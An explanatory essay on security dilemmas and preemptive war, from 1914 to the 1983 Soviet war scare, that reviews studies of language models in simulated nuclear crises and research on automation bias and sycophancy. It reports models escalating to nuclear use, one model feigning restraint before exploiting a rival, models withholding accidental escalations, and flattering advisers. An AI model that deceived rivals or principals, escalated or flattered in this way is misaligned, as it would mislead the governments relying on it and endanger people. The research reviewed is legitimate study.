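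Lindley's databases do not record how close a feared attack was, so he cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. If Reiter is right about preemption, most of Lindley's cases must be preventive. The databases also do not show that security seekers often fight each other by mistake. Lindley's basic rule counts a war as preemptive or preventive when a state content with the status quo attacks one that wants to change it, so in those cases the fear had some basis. The databases could also undercount wars driven by fear, because a frightened state that seized neighbouring land as a buffer might appear in them as an aggressor.

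Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argues that the frequency of war in broad historical periods also runs against the theory's predictions about the offence-defence balance. One possible explanation is that governments are more careful about starting wars when attack is easy, because defeat can mean losing the state.

These findings weaken the claim that frightened states often shoot first, but they are much less informative about the other harm fear can do. Orland and Vesk could spend a fifth of their income on missiles for fifty years and never appear in a list of wars. Reiter's figures also exclude near misses, so the Soviet war scare of 1983 would not have counted. Suppose each severe crisis between nuclear powers has a 3 per cent chance of ending in a preemptive strike. After twenty such crises, there would still be a 54 per cent chance that no strike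 had happened. A few decades without a strike are therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. Counting wars also gives each one the same weight, although one of Reiter's three preemptive wars killed about nine million soldiers.

Fear of a surprise attack can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons. *Preemptive War*, a Game Theory 101 teaching page on bargaining theory, points out that even a first-strike advantage too small to cause a war by itself narrows the range of possible deals. In the $100 game, suppose each side overestimates its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. If neither gains from moving first, each expects $45 from war, and an even split satisfies both. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each expects $55 from striking first, and no split can satisfy both. A historian would probably blame the resulting war on overconfidence, although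 the same overconfidence would not have caused a war without the first-strike advantage.

### Germany and Britain before 1914

Reiter's count includes the First World War only if Germany attacked because it feared attack, which historians have debated for a century. They also disagree about whether fear drove the naval race before the war.

The naval race, read as a spiral, resembles the story of Orland and Vesk. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898 to protect its growing trade and standing. Britain imported much of its food and had a small army, so it could not tolerate a rival fleet near its coast. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every existing battleship, and both countries had to build the new type. Each could sincerely describe its own ships as defensive.

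Other historians attribute Germany's naval programme to ambition. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran it, wanted a fleet strong enough in the North Sea that Britain would rather make concessions than fight it. In 1912 talks, Germany asked Britain to promise neutrality in return for slower German shipbuilding. A state that only wanted to protect its trade would have had less need for such a promise, though a state afraid of war with France and Russia might have wanted it badly.

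If Germany was building ships out of fear, British restraint should have slowed it, whereas an ambitious Germany should have seen restraint as an opportunity. Britain's Liberal government trimmed its programme in 1906 and offered to cut further if other powers agreed to limits at the Hague conference of 1907. In 1908, Germany raised its own rate to four large ships a year. This fits ambition better, but not conclusively, because the British cuts were small and Germany was also responding to the *Dreadnought*. The end of the race also fits the deterrence model, since Britain outbuilt Germany, which from 1912 put more of its money into its army. But British firmness had a drawback, because the rivalry had pushed Britain towards France and Russia and left German leaders feeling surrounded.

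The argument about July 1914 is fiercer. On the spiral reading, each power mobilised because it feared being caught unprepared, and war plans that relied on speed left diplomats too little time. The German historian Fritz Fischer rejected this in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961). He argued that Germany's leaders had accepted the risk of a major war, and partly wanted one, to make their country a world power. His main evidence included a programme of annexations and economic domination that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved in September 1914. Because the programme was written after the fighting began, it is weaker evidence of what Germany's leaders wanted in July.

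Later historians disagree. John Röhl defended much of Fischer's case, and stressed a meeting in December 1912 at which the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted war "the sooner the better". Christopher Clark spread responsibility among all the powers in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). The political scientist Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German planners had not expected a quick, easy victory. If Lieber is right, belief in the power of the offensive had less influence than Jervis supposed.

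Moltke's remark suggests a third reading, in which Germany fought a preventive war because rearmament would make Russia too strong by about 1917. On this reading Germany acted from fear, but not the mutual fear of the strike game, and reassurance about Russia's current intentions would not have removed it.

Berlin seems to have gambled for most of July and become frightened at the end, which gives some support to each reading. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its full support at the start of the month. On 27 July it passed on a British proposal for talks but let Vienna know that Berlin did not favour the proposal. A government that wanted only safety should have welcomed mediation. On the night of 29 July, after a warning that Britain would probably not stay out, Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary to halt at Belgrade. By then Russia was close to general mobilisation and Moltke was pressing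 for Germany to follow.

A loyal AI in London would have struggled to turn this into advice. If Germany was gambling, Britain should have warned it clearly and early. If the powers were caught in a spiral, an early promise to fight might have made Russia and France less cautious and brought mobilisation forward.

### Judging which kind of rival it is

Obedient AI advisers would face this choice whenever a government asked whether to build up its forces. Suppose a greedy Vesk has a 30 per cent chance of attacking over the next decade if Orland holds back, and a 5 per cent chance if Orland arms heavily. If Vesk is instead a security seeker, the chance of war is 2 per cent if Orland holds back and 10 per cent if it arms, because a frightened Vesk may strike first.

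If there is a 10 per cent chance that Vesk is greedy, holding back carries a 5 per cent risk of war and arming a risk of nearly 10 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 16 per cent from holding back and 7.5 per cent from arming. The two policies are equally dangerous when the chance that Vesk is greedy is about 24 per cent. An adviser that underestimates this chance may invite an attack. In simulated crises, aggressive players have exploited restrained models. An adviser that overestimates it may cause the war it is trying to prevent.

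The 24 per cent threshold depends on how provocative the weapons are. If heavy arming raised a frightened Vesk's risk of war only to 4 per cent, Orland should arm whenever it thought the chance that Vesk was greedy was above about 7 per cent. The adviser therefore has to judge both what Vesk wants and how Vesk would react, and disputes among historians leave both judgments very uncertain. Two equally loyal AIs could give opposite advice because one had learned to see 1914 as a spiral of mutual fear and the other as a German bid for power.

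*Striking First* notes that easily visible objects and actions reveal only so much about a state's intentions, and that better intelligence collection can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Sometimes the adviser can avoid the choice by finding defences, such as mines along the river, that would stop a greedy Vesk without frightening a peaceful one. Where no such defences exist, it has to choose a policy and then learn from what Vesk does next.

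Orland could easily learn the wrong thing from Vesk's response. Suppose Orland starts with a 24 per cent estimate that Vesk is greedy, arms, and sees Vesk arm in return. If 90 per cent of greedy states and 80 per cent of security seekers would have done so, the estimate should rise only to 26 per cent. But if Orland mistakenly assumed, as Acheson did in 1949, that its rival knew it to be peaceful, it might think that only 20 per cent of security seekers would arm in return. Its estimate would then jump to 59 per cent, and it would arm again. Orland's AI has been truthfully told that its government wants only to be safe, but it could still make this mistake if it failed to account for Vesk not having had the same assurance.

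## How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI judges a rival by putting language models in charge of states in simulated crises. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text and answers questions in writing, and American defence and diplomatic agencies have started to use such models. The simulations are the closest available evidence of what a machine might tell Orland or Vesk, although most differ in important ways from the situation of two frightened states.

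Two studies from 2024 raised early concerns. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Most of the five models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some drifted into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a raw version of GPT-4, the only one of the five not trained on people's ratings of its answers. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers varied with the scenario.

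### A crisis that somebody has to win

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, which loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their rival's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Their actions did not have to match their announcements.

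Press accounts have attached the figure of 95 per cent to different findings, and Payne uses it for two. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as putting forces on alert. In 20 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, in most cases against a military target. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached that level three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a harsher one to represent accidents.

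Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model picked any of them in roughly 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times. After a move at the nuclear level, which includes threats and alerts, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. Opponents de-escalated less often after actual nuclear use, though Payne gives the rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

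The scoring explains part of this. On each turn, territory passed to whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between them, and a side that got five points ahead won. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the game didn't reward the outcome two security seekers would want, in which neither takes anything from the other. But the scoring can't explain all of it. The ladder of actions ran up to 1,000 points, and the symbolic gesture sat only five points below returning to the start line, so choosing it would have given up almost no territory. The briefings probably mattered too. In one scenario, the models read that their allies were watching and would reconsider their security ties if the models backed down.

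### What happened to the restrained player

In that scenario, which Payne calls a test of alliance leadership, the outcome depended heavily on which models were playing. Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base and ended after 19 turns. GPT-5.2 playing itself lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two states' forces and dispute were the same in every game, so Payne concludes that the models' own tendencies mattered more than their situation. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any competent advisers would end up in the same spiral, because each pairing played one game.

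GPT-5.2's restraint hurt it against other models, and it lost all four games it played against them without a deadline. Over the tournament it made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, but usually did not act on them, so its opponents learned to ignore them. By turn 13 of one game, Claude had used a nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 was still only signalling. Claude described this in its notes as the moment to break its rival's resolve. GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent took restraint for weakness, but stayed restrained. Such an adviser would serve a government badly against a greedy rival, as the deterrence model predicts.

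The same advice looks much better against a different rival. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side lost about half a point of territory in 40 turns, a tenth of what it would take to lose the game, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne describes this as a stalemate produced by mutual passivity, but two governments that wanted only to be safe would probably consider it the best result of the tournament.

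GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons when a game had a deadline. It used them in all eight of its deadline games, six of which it won, but in only one in six of its games without a deadline. One deadline game was a contest over mineral rights, which would all go to whoever held more territory on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative was certain defeat, used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won. In a game about the survival of its government, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19, when Gemini expected it to stick to conventional weapons.

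If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among the eight games with deadlines and none among the four without, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The briefings might explain the pattern instead, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which had alarming texts. The briefing on the government's survival included a statement that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. But GPT-5.2 also went nuclear in the contest over minerals, which had no such language. A state that expects its rival to overtake it faces something like a deadline, so an AI adviser that looks calm in tests without deadlines might still recommend a preventive war.

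Opponents who had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 were poorly prepared when it escalated. Late in a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude was otherwise the most accurate forecaster of the three models. GPT-5.2 tended to expect milder moves than its rivals made, and Gemini tended to expect harsher ones. In the strike game, an adviser with Gemini's bias would overestimate the chance of attack and recommend striking too often.

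In 18 of the 21 games, an accident made at least one move harsher than the model had intended. Only the model that made the move knew this. The simulation prompted it to consider telling its opponent, which could have been reassuring, but no model ever did. Gemini wrote in one game that it would exploit the impression of recklessness, and opponents read accidents as deliberate aggression. An honest explanation might not have achieved much, because a greedy state could also claim an accident and its rival had no way to check. But explaining had little downside, so a loyal adviser to a security seeker should at least have tried it.

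Giving both sides the same model did not reliably calm them either, although Goldstein's argument about similar analysts suggests that it might. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. Payne thinks both sides escalated with confidence because each believed the other's threats. But each model played itself in a different scenario: Claude in a rising power's challenge to a declining one, GPT-5.2 in the alliance test, and Gemini in the contest over minerals. The difference between Claude's seven turns and GPT-5.2's forty may be due as much to the scenarios as to the models.

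### Two games about a first strike

One scenario, First Strike Fear, comes close to the worst day in the strike game. The models read that their intelligence agencies had high confidence that the rival was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear attack. They also read that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. These claims put the chance of attack far above the strike game's threshold, so an AI that believed all of them would have to recommend striking first.

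In a simulated crisis against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to the start line, reasoning that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and had significant gaps. That assessment also appeared in its briefing, in the profile of the rival leader. On turn 4, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for preparations to attack, called this a security dilemma, and de-escalated. Gemini de-escalated as well.

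Gemini also launched the tournament's only deliberate all-out nuclear attack in this scenario, again on turn 4. The attack was on GPT-5.2, in a separate game from the one in which Claude reached out. By Gemini's account, GPT-5.2 had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while steadily increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons. Gemini thus backed down when its rival did and attacked when its rival seemed about to attack. The theory of reassurance would predict this, though with one game of each kind it could also be chance.

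But once Gemini had stepped back, Claude gradually built up pressure, had issued what it called a final warning by turn 7, and won outright. Claude appears from its notes to have been playing Alpha, which Payne had cast as the aggressor in every game. It understood the security dilemma, used a conciliatory move to get through the dangerous early turns, and then took the territory. An adviser that can explain a spiral well can also use that understanding to help a greedy state, and Gemini could not have told from the early turns whether it was facing one.

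### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round, a player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. In the basic version, two players did not know how many rounds there would be. Other versions added a third player, told the players that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them post messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four large language models (LLMs), for 320 games in total. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for single models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

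| Model | Two players, unknown length | Three players | Known last round | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The instructions ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so these players were not security seekers. The best outcome was to attack while the other player did nothing, followed by mutual restraint and then mutual attack, with being attacked while doing nothing last.

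The ranking explains why a known last round always led to war. In round ten there is no future left to protect, so both players should attack. Since both know this, they gain nothing by holding back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gemini's notes contain this reasoning step by step. It would fail at round ten for two security seekers, because each would prefer to wait if it expected its rival to wait. The 100 per cent war rate therefore shows that the models followed the incentives they had, but we can learn little from it about how they would advise a frightened government.

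Some of the reasoning would carry over to security seekers, however. GPT-5's justification for one attack was that it guaranteed avoiding the worst outcome. Being caught passive is also the worst outcome for a security seeker, so one that reasoned this way would attack too, however unlikely the danger. Claude Sonnet's responses to the same instructions reached the opposite conclusion, treating the unknown number of rounds as a reason to test whether the other player would cooperate. Claude Sonnet had no wars in the basic version.

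In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before either player had seen the other do anything.

This timing also makes it unclear how messages reduced war. Each player posted its message along with its move, and the other player could read it only from the next round on. Yet 33 of the 34 wars in this version again began in the first round, and the whole fall in the number of wars, from 52 to 34, came from that round, before anyone had read a message. The prospect of talking may have made restraint look more promising, or the changed instructions may simply have made the game sound more cooperative. In the games that continued, some players used messages constructively. GPT-5 proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one round ahead, which would remove the danger of surprise if both sides kept to the rule.

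Adding a third player made restraint harder, and in 33 of the 65 wars in the three-player version, all three players attacked at once. More rivals can be dangerous even for security seekers. If Orland thinks each of two neighbours has a 30 per cent chance of attacking, and the two decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 51 per cent. In the first version of the strike game, that is just high enough to make striking less bad than waiting, although Orland would have waited if it had faced only one neighbour.

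### Asking the same question twice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so giving advice is a more realistic role for a language model than giving orders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models as advisers. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the researchers inserted real states for the models to advise. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

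The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their crisis answers. Both ERNIE and GLM are Chinese. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models behaved much more calmly than those in Payne's study, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. This is most likely because each question asked for one decision, with no score and no rival pulling ahead over many turns.

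The models' inconsistency is more worrying. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of crisis questions, from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from changing the order of the options each time and from the models' usual randomness, which officials would also encounter in ordinary use. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in one run out of five, staff who ask five times have a 67 per cent chance of seeing the suggestion at least once, and an officer who wants that answer can keep asking until it appears.

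Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers varied widely depending on which state they were advising. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found nearly the reverse in general foreign-policy questions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the models in that benchmark as most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

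On arms control, GLM and Gemini recommended against cooperating about 70 per cent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 recommended cooperating in more than half their answers. But the models could only answer yes or no. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. The theory of commitment recommends conditional promises, so the yes-or-no format may have made the models look more hostile to arms control than they were.

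The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise one side in the last round of a board game about a scarce resource. Only that side had nuclear weapons and the rival could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory at no risk. The instructions also said that the leadership expected to win. When the two sides held equal shares, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning comfortably, it recommended launching in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

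Touchent then told the model which language to reason in, in runs where its side was winning. With an English prompt, it launched in 40 per cent of runs without this instruction, 93 per cent when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral objections to killing, which the prompt had left out. But GPT-5.2 and four other models recommended launching in most runs in every language. French lowered Claude Sonnet's launch rate when its side was already winning, and raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53 per cent to 100.

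Touchent's game contains no security dilemma, since the rival poses no nuclear threat and the aim is simply to win, but it does raise a question about obedience. Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning in Japanese while its side was losing, declined to launch in more than half its runs, accepting defeat against its instructions. The experiment cannot show whether the model judged that a real government would not want to kill millions to win a contest over a resource, which would still be obedience in Christiano's sense, or acted on its own moral view, which would be closer to value-aligned AI. Either way, Orland and Vesk could buy the same model and receive different advice because their officials write in different languages.

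Elbaum and Panter think users can control much of this behaviour without technical skill. They reran the neutral scenario of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Turning down the setting that controls how random the model's answers are cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent, although the summary described the security dilemma, warning among other things that rivals may see offensive weapons as threatening.

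They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs for each setting are thin evidence for that. The experiment also did not test the main risk of restraint, which is losing to a more aggressive opponent. The same model ran all eight nations with the same instructions, so a restrained nation never met an aggressive one, and the scores did not record whether any nation achieved its aims. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's games suggest that a nation could lose if it alone received the calming prompt. Prompts can also make models more likely to escalate. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic strike increased the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant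 effect on the other five models.

### Leaders, advisers and what the models were told to want

In the games that Rivera, Payne and Chupilkin ran, the model made the state's decisions, and nobody could question its reasoning or overrule it. These games therefore do not show how leaders respond to a machine's advice. Jensen and colleagues, and Touchent, asked models for advice, but each run consisted of one question and one answer. The model could not ask for more intelligence, consult an ally or suggest a private message to the other side, steps that a good adviser to a frightened government would probably try first.

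The states' goals matter more than the models' roles. None of the instructions in these experiments described the government as a security seeker. Payne's players competed for territory, Chupilkin's ranked an unanswered attack above peace, and Touchent's adviser had orders to win. Jensen and colleagues let the models infer what each state wanted. A model that attacked in these games may have been serving its principal faithfully, so the results are weak evidence about whether obedient AI would lead two security seekers into war.

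The models may also have treated the exercises as games. Touchent chose the board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. A model that refuses the direct question but launches in the game might do either when advising a real government. The models' age is another limit. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and the benchmark's results hold only for the versions it tested.

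It would be useful and easy to rerun Chupilkin's game with the top two outcomes in the ranking swapped, so that mutual restraint became the best outcome. Wars that came from the temptation to attack a passive rival should then disappear, including most of the wars in the version with a known last round. Wars that came from a determination to avoid the worst outcome would remain, and GPT-5's notes suggest there would be some.

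## How leaders use machine warnings and advice

In the simulations, the models could launch missiles without a president's approval. Orland and Vesk each have a president, so a machine adviser can start or prevent a war only by influencing her decisions. She may trust the machine too much, prefer one that gives the answers she wants, or ignore it when it is right. Something like each of these happened in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union feared an American attack and built a computer program to estimate the danger.

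### A score for the balance of power

Soviet leaders in the late 1970s remembered June 1941, when Stalin's government failed to react to warnings of the German invasion. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told them that it could no longer judge the balance with the United States without a computer model, and it began using one in 1979. Historians call the model and the intelligence operation that grew around it RYaN, from the Russian for nuclear missile attack. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government declassified in 2015.

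The KGB's model combined about 40,000 weighted facts about military, political and economic strength, reportedly the kinds of factor that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, would prefer to be at 70, and would be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. The model's only treatment of American intentions was the analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. American missiles bought for protection would therefore have lowered the Soviet score as much as the same missiles bought for an attack.

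The Advisory Board could not establish how much weight Soviet leaders gave the score. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to them. The declassified text also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that Moscow would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. That would have been closer to a preventive war than a preemptive strike, because the trigger would have been Soviet decline. But the Board found no evidence that the armed forces had linked the model to their plans, or that the leadership had made plans based on the scores. The timing also counts against a strong influence. By 1984 the score was 15 points below the level the experts considered safe, yet by the middle of that year the KGB's sense of urgency about a surprise attack was fading.

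### Asking only for signs of an attack

For RYaN, the KGB also sent people out to look for evidence. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and would soon lead the country, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. In February 1983 the KGB ordered its stations in NATO countries to watch for war preparations and to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The signs included the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and later orders to London added activity at banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) catalogued such signs for the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services.

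Moscow asked how close the attack was but paid little attention to how often the same signs would appear if no attack was coming. Its London station reported a local campaign for blood donors. Suppose that Britain holds such campaigns in 95 per cent of the fortnights before a war and in 90 per cent of ordinary fortnights. If the chance of an attack starts at 1 per cent, five independent signs like this should raise it to 1.3 per cent. An analyst who wrongly believed that each sign was three times as likely before a war would raise it to 71 per cent.

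According to the Advisory Board, none of the political officers who worked on RYaN in London thought an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken and that the station had made matters worse by sending alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. But the station kept sending them. In March 1984 the chief told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise described in a British newspaper, and the story reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised the station that month and called its item about blood donors especially interesting. It also shared a NATO document calling for better crisis communications, which might have made an accidental war less likely, and described the document as a significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack.

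Reports that nothing had happened could have slowed this down, but London often failed to send them. The Board called the result a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which made them more anxious.

An obedient AI could break such a cycle or speed it up, depending on what its government asked for. If Moscow had asked it to keep the country safe, it could have compared the blood campaign with those of previous years before reporting it. If Moscow had asked it only for warning signs, it could have searched every British newspaper every morning. If a catalogue lists 300 signs and each has a 5 per cent chance of turning up by coincidence in any fortnight, a search that misses nothing will find about 15 in a peaceful fortnight, far more than a few bored officers would have reported.

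### How close the war scare came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. That year's scenario moved NATO's forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. In February, KGB orders had described NATO's nuclear consultations as probably one stage of immediate preparation for an attack, so the exercise closely resembled what Soviet officers were watching for.

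In an unusual response, Soviet aircrews in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. The alert ended on 11 November. The Advisory Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found it hard to tell how worried they were. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, treats the scare as real. In *Apocalypse Averted*, the journalist Kaplan (2021) argues from documents released later that the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

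The historian Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact states, he finds that RYaN was still a research and development project in November 1983, far from able to warn of an imminent attack. Several other scholars also doubt the near miss, and Miles notes that the doubt is firmest among those who make the most use of Eastern sources. In their memoirs, Soviet officials pass over Able Archer and treat the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the dangerous moment. About two months after warning his officers of a possible first strike, Andropov privately told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

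Miles has the stronger argument about RYaN itself. The Board's examples of the reporting cycle date from 1984, after Able Archer, so they cannot explain the alert. The alert is harder to dismiss, but commanders who thought an attack unlikely could have moved weapons and grounded training flights as precautions, to avoid being caught unprepared. American documents cannot settle what Soviet leaders believed, and the KGB's archives have never been generally open. Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified records, describes East German secret police documents showing that the KGB received money for 300 new RYaN posts. The documents also suggest that people in both services worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over the project.

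It therefore seems well established that the reporting cycle was a fault in how the KGB worked, but not that it contributed to the danger of 1983.

### Leaders who defer too much

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were incoming. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not treat the attack as real. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with averting a panicked retaliation. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. His judgement drew on what an American president would be trying to achieve, which the system did not take into account.

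Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to rely on a machine's advice more than its record justifies. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also responded to the task's difficulty and to whether the researchers had described the adviser as competent or well tested.

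If this pattern carries over to governments, the leaders most likely to trust AI too much are those who have used it for a year or two and found it impressive, which probably describes many ministers today. The participants were members of the public, however, and identifying an aircraft on a screen is very different from deciding whether Vesk is about to attack. Generals may be more sceptical because they have seen equipment fail, or less sceptical because they have learned to trust procedures.

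Deferring to a machine's advice is often sensible. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, says that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. A president who overruled such a system on a hunch would usually do worse than one who deferred to it.

Orland's president loses an independent check if she defers to its AI. Suppose that the AI is right about Vesk 90 per cent of the time and her intelligence staff, working separately, are right 80 per cent of the time. When the two agree, they are wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. If the staff read the AI's answer first and simply adopt it, they will always agree, and the shared answer will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The president may still feel as sure as if the staff had worked separately. Making the staff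 write down their own estimate before they see the AI's would take little effort and would preserve most of the benefit of a separate check.

### Advisers that flatter

The KGB's London officers told headquarters what it wanted to hear. Language models have a similar tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

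They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Unlike a quarrel between friends, a crisis between states also involves staff, allies and parliaments. But the effect of flattering advice matches the failure of empathy that Jervis described and Dean Acheson showed in 1949. If Orland's president asks whether Vesk is only pretending to be alarmed by her missiles, a flattering AI adviser will give her reasons to think so.

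Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 45 per cent and would strike at 50 per cent. She asks her AI whether she is right to fear an attack, and it agrees. If she believes it is right 80 per cent of the time, she should raise her estimate to 77 per cent and strike. But if the system would have agreed with any fear she voiced, its agreement is not evidence, and she should keep her estimate at 45 per cent.

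A flattering system is not really obedient in Christiano's sense, since a president wants to be safe more than she wants to be agreed with. But she may not be able to tell a flattering system from an obedient one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the model that harmed their judgement, so a government that chose the system its officials liked best could well buy a flattering one. Staff could test for flattery by giving the system the same evidence twice, once as if the president feared an attack and once as if she doubted it, and seeing whether the answer changed.

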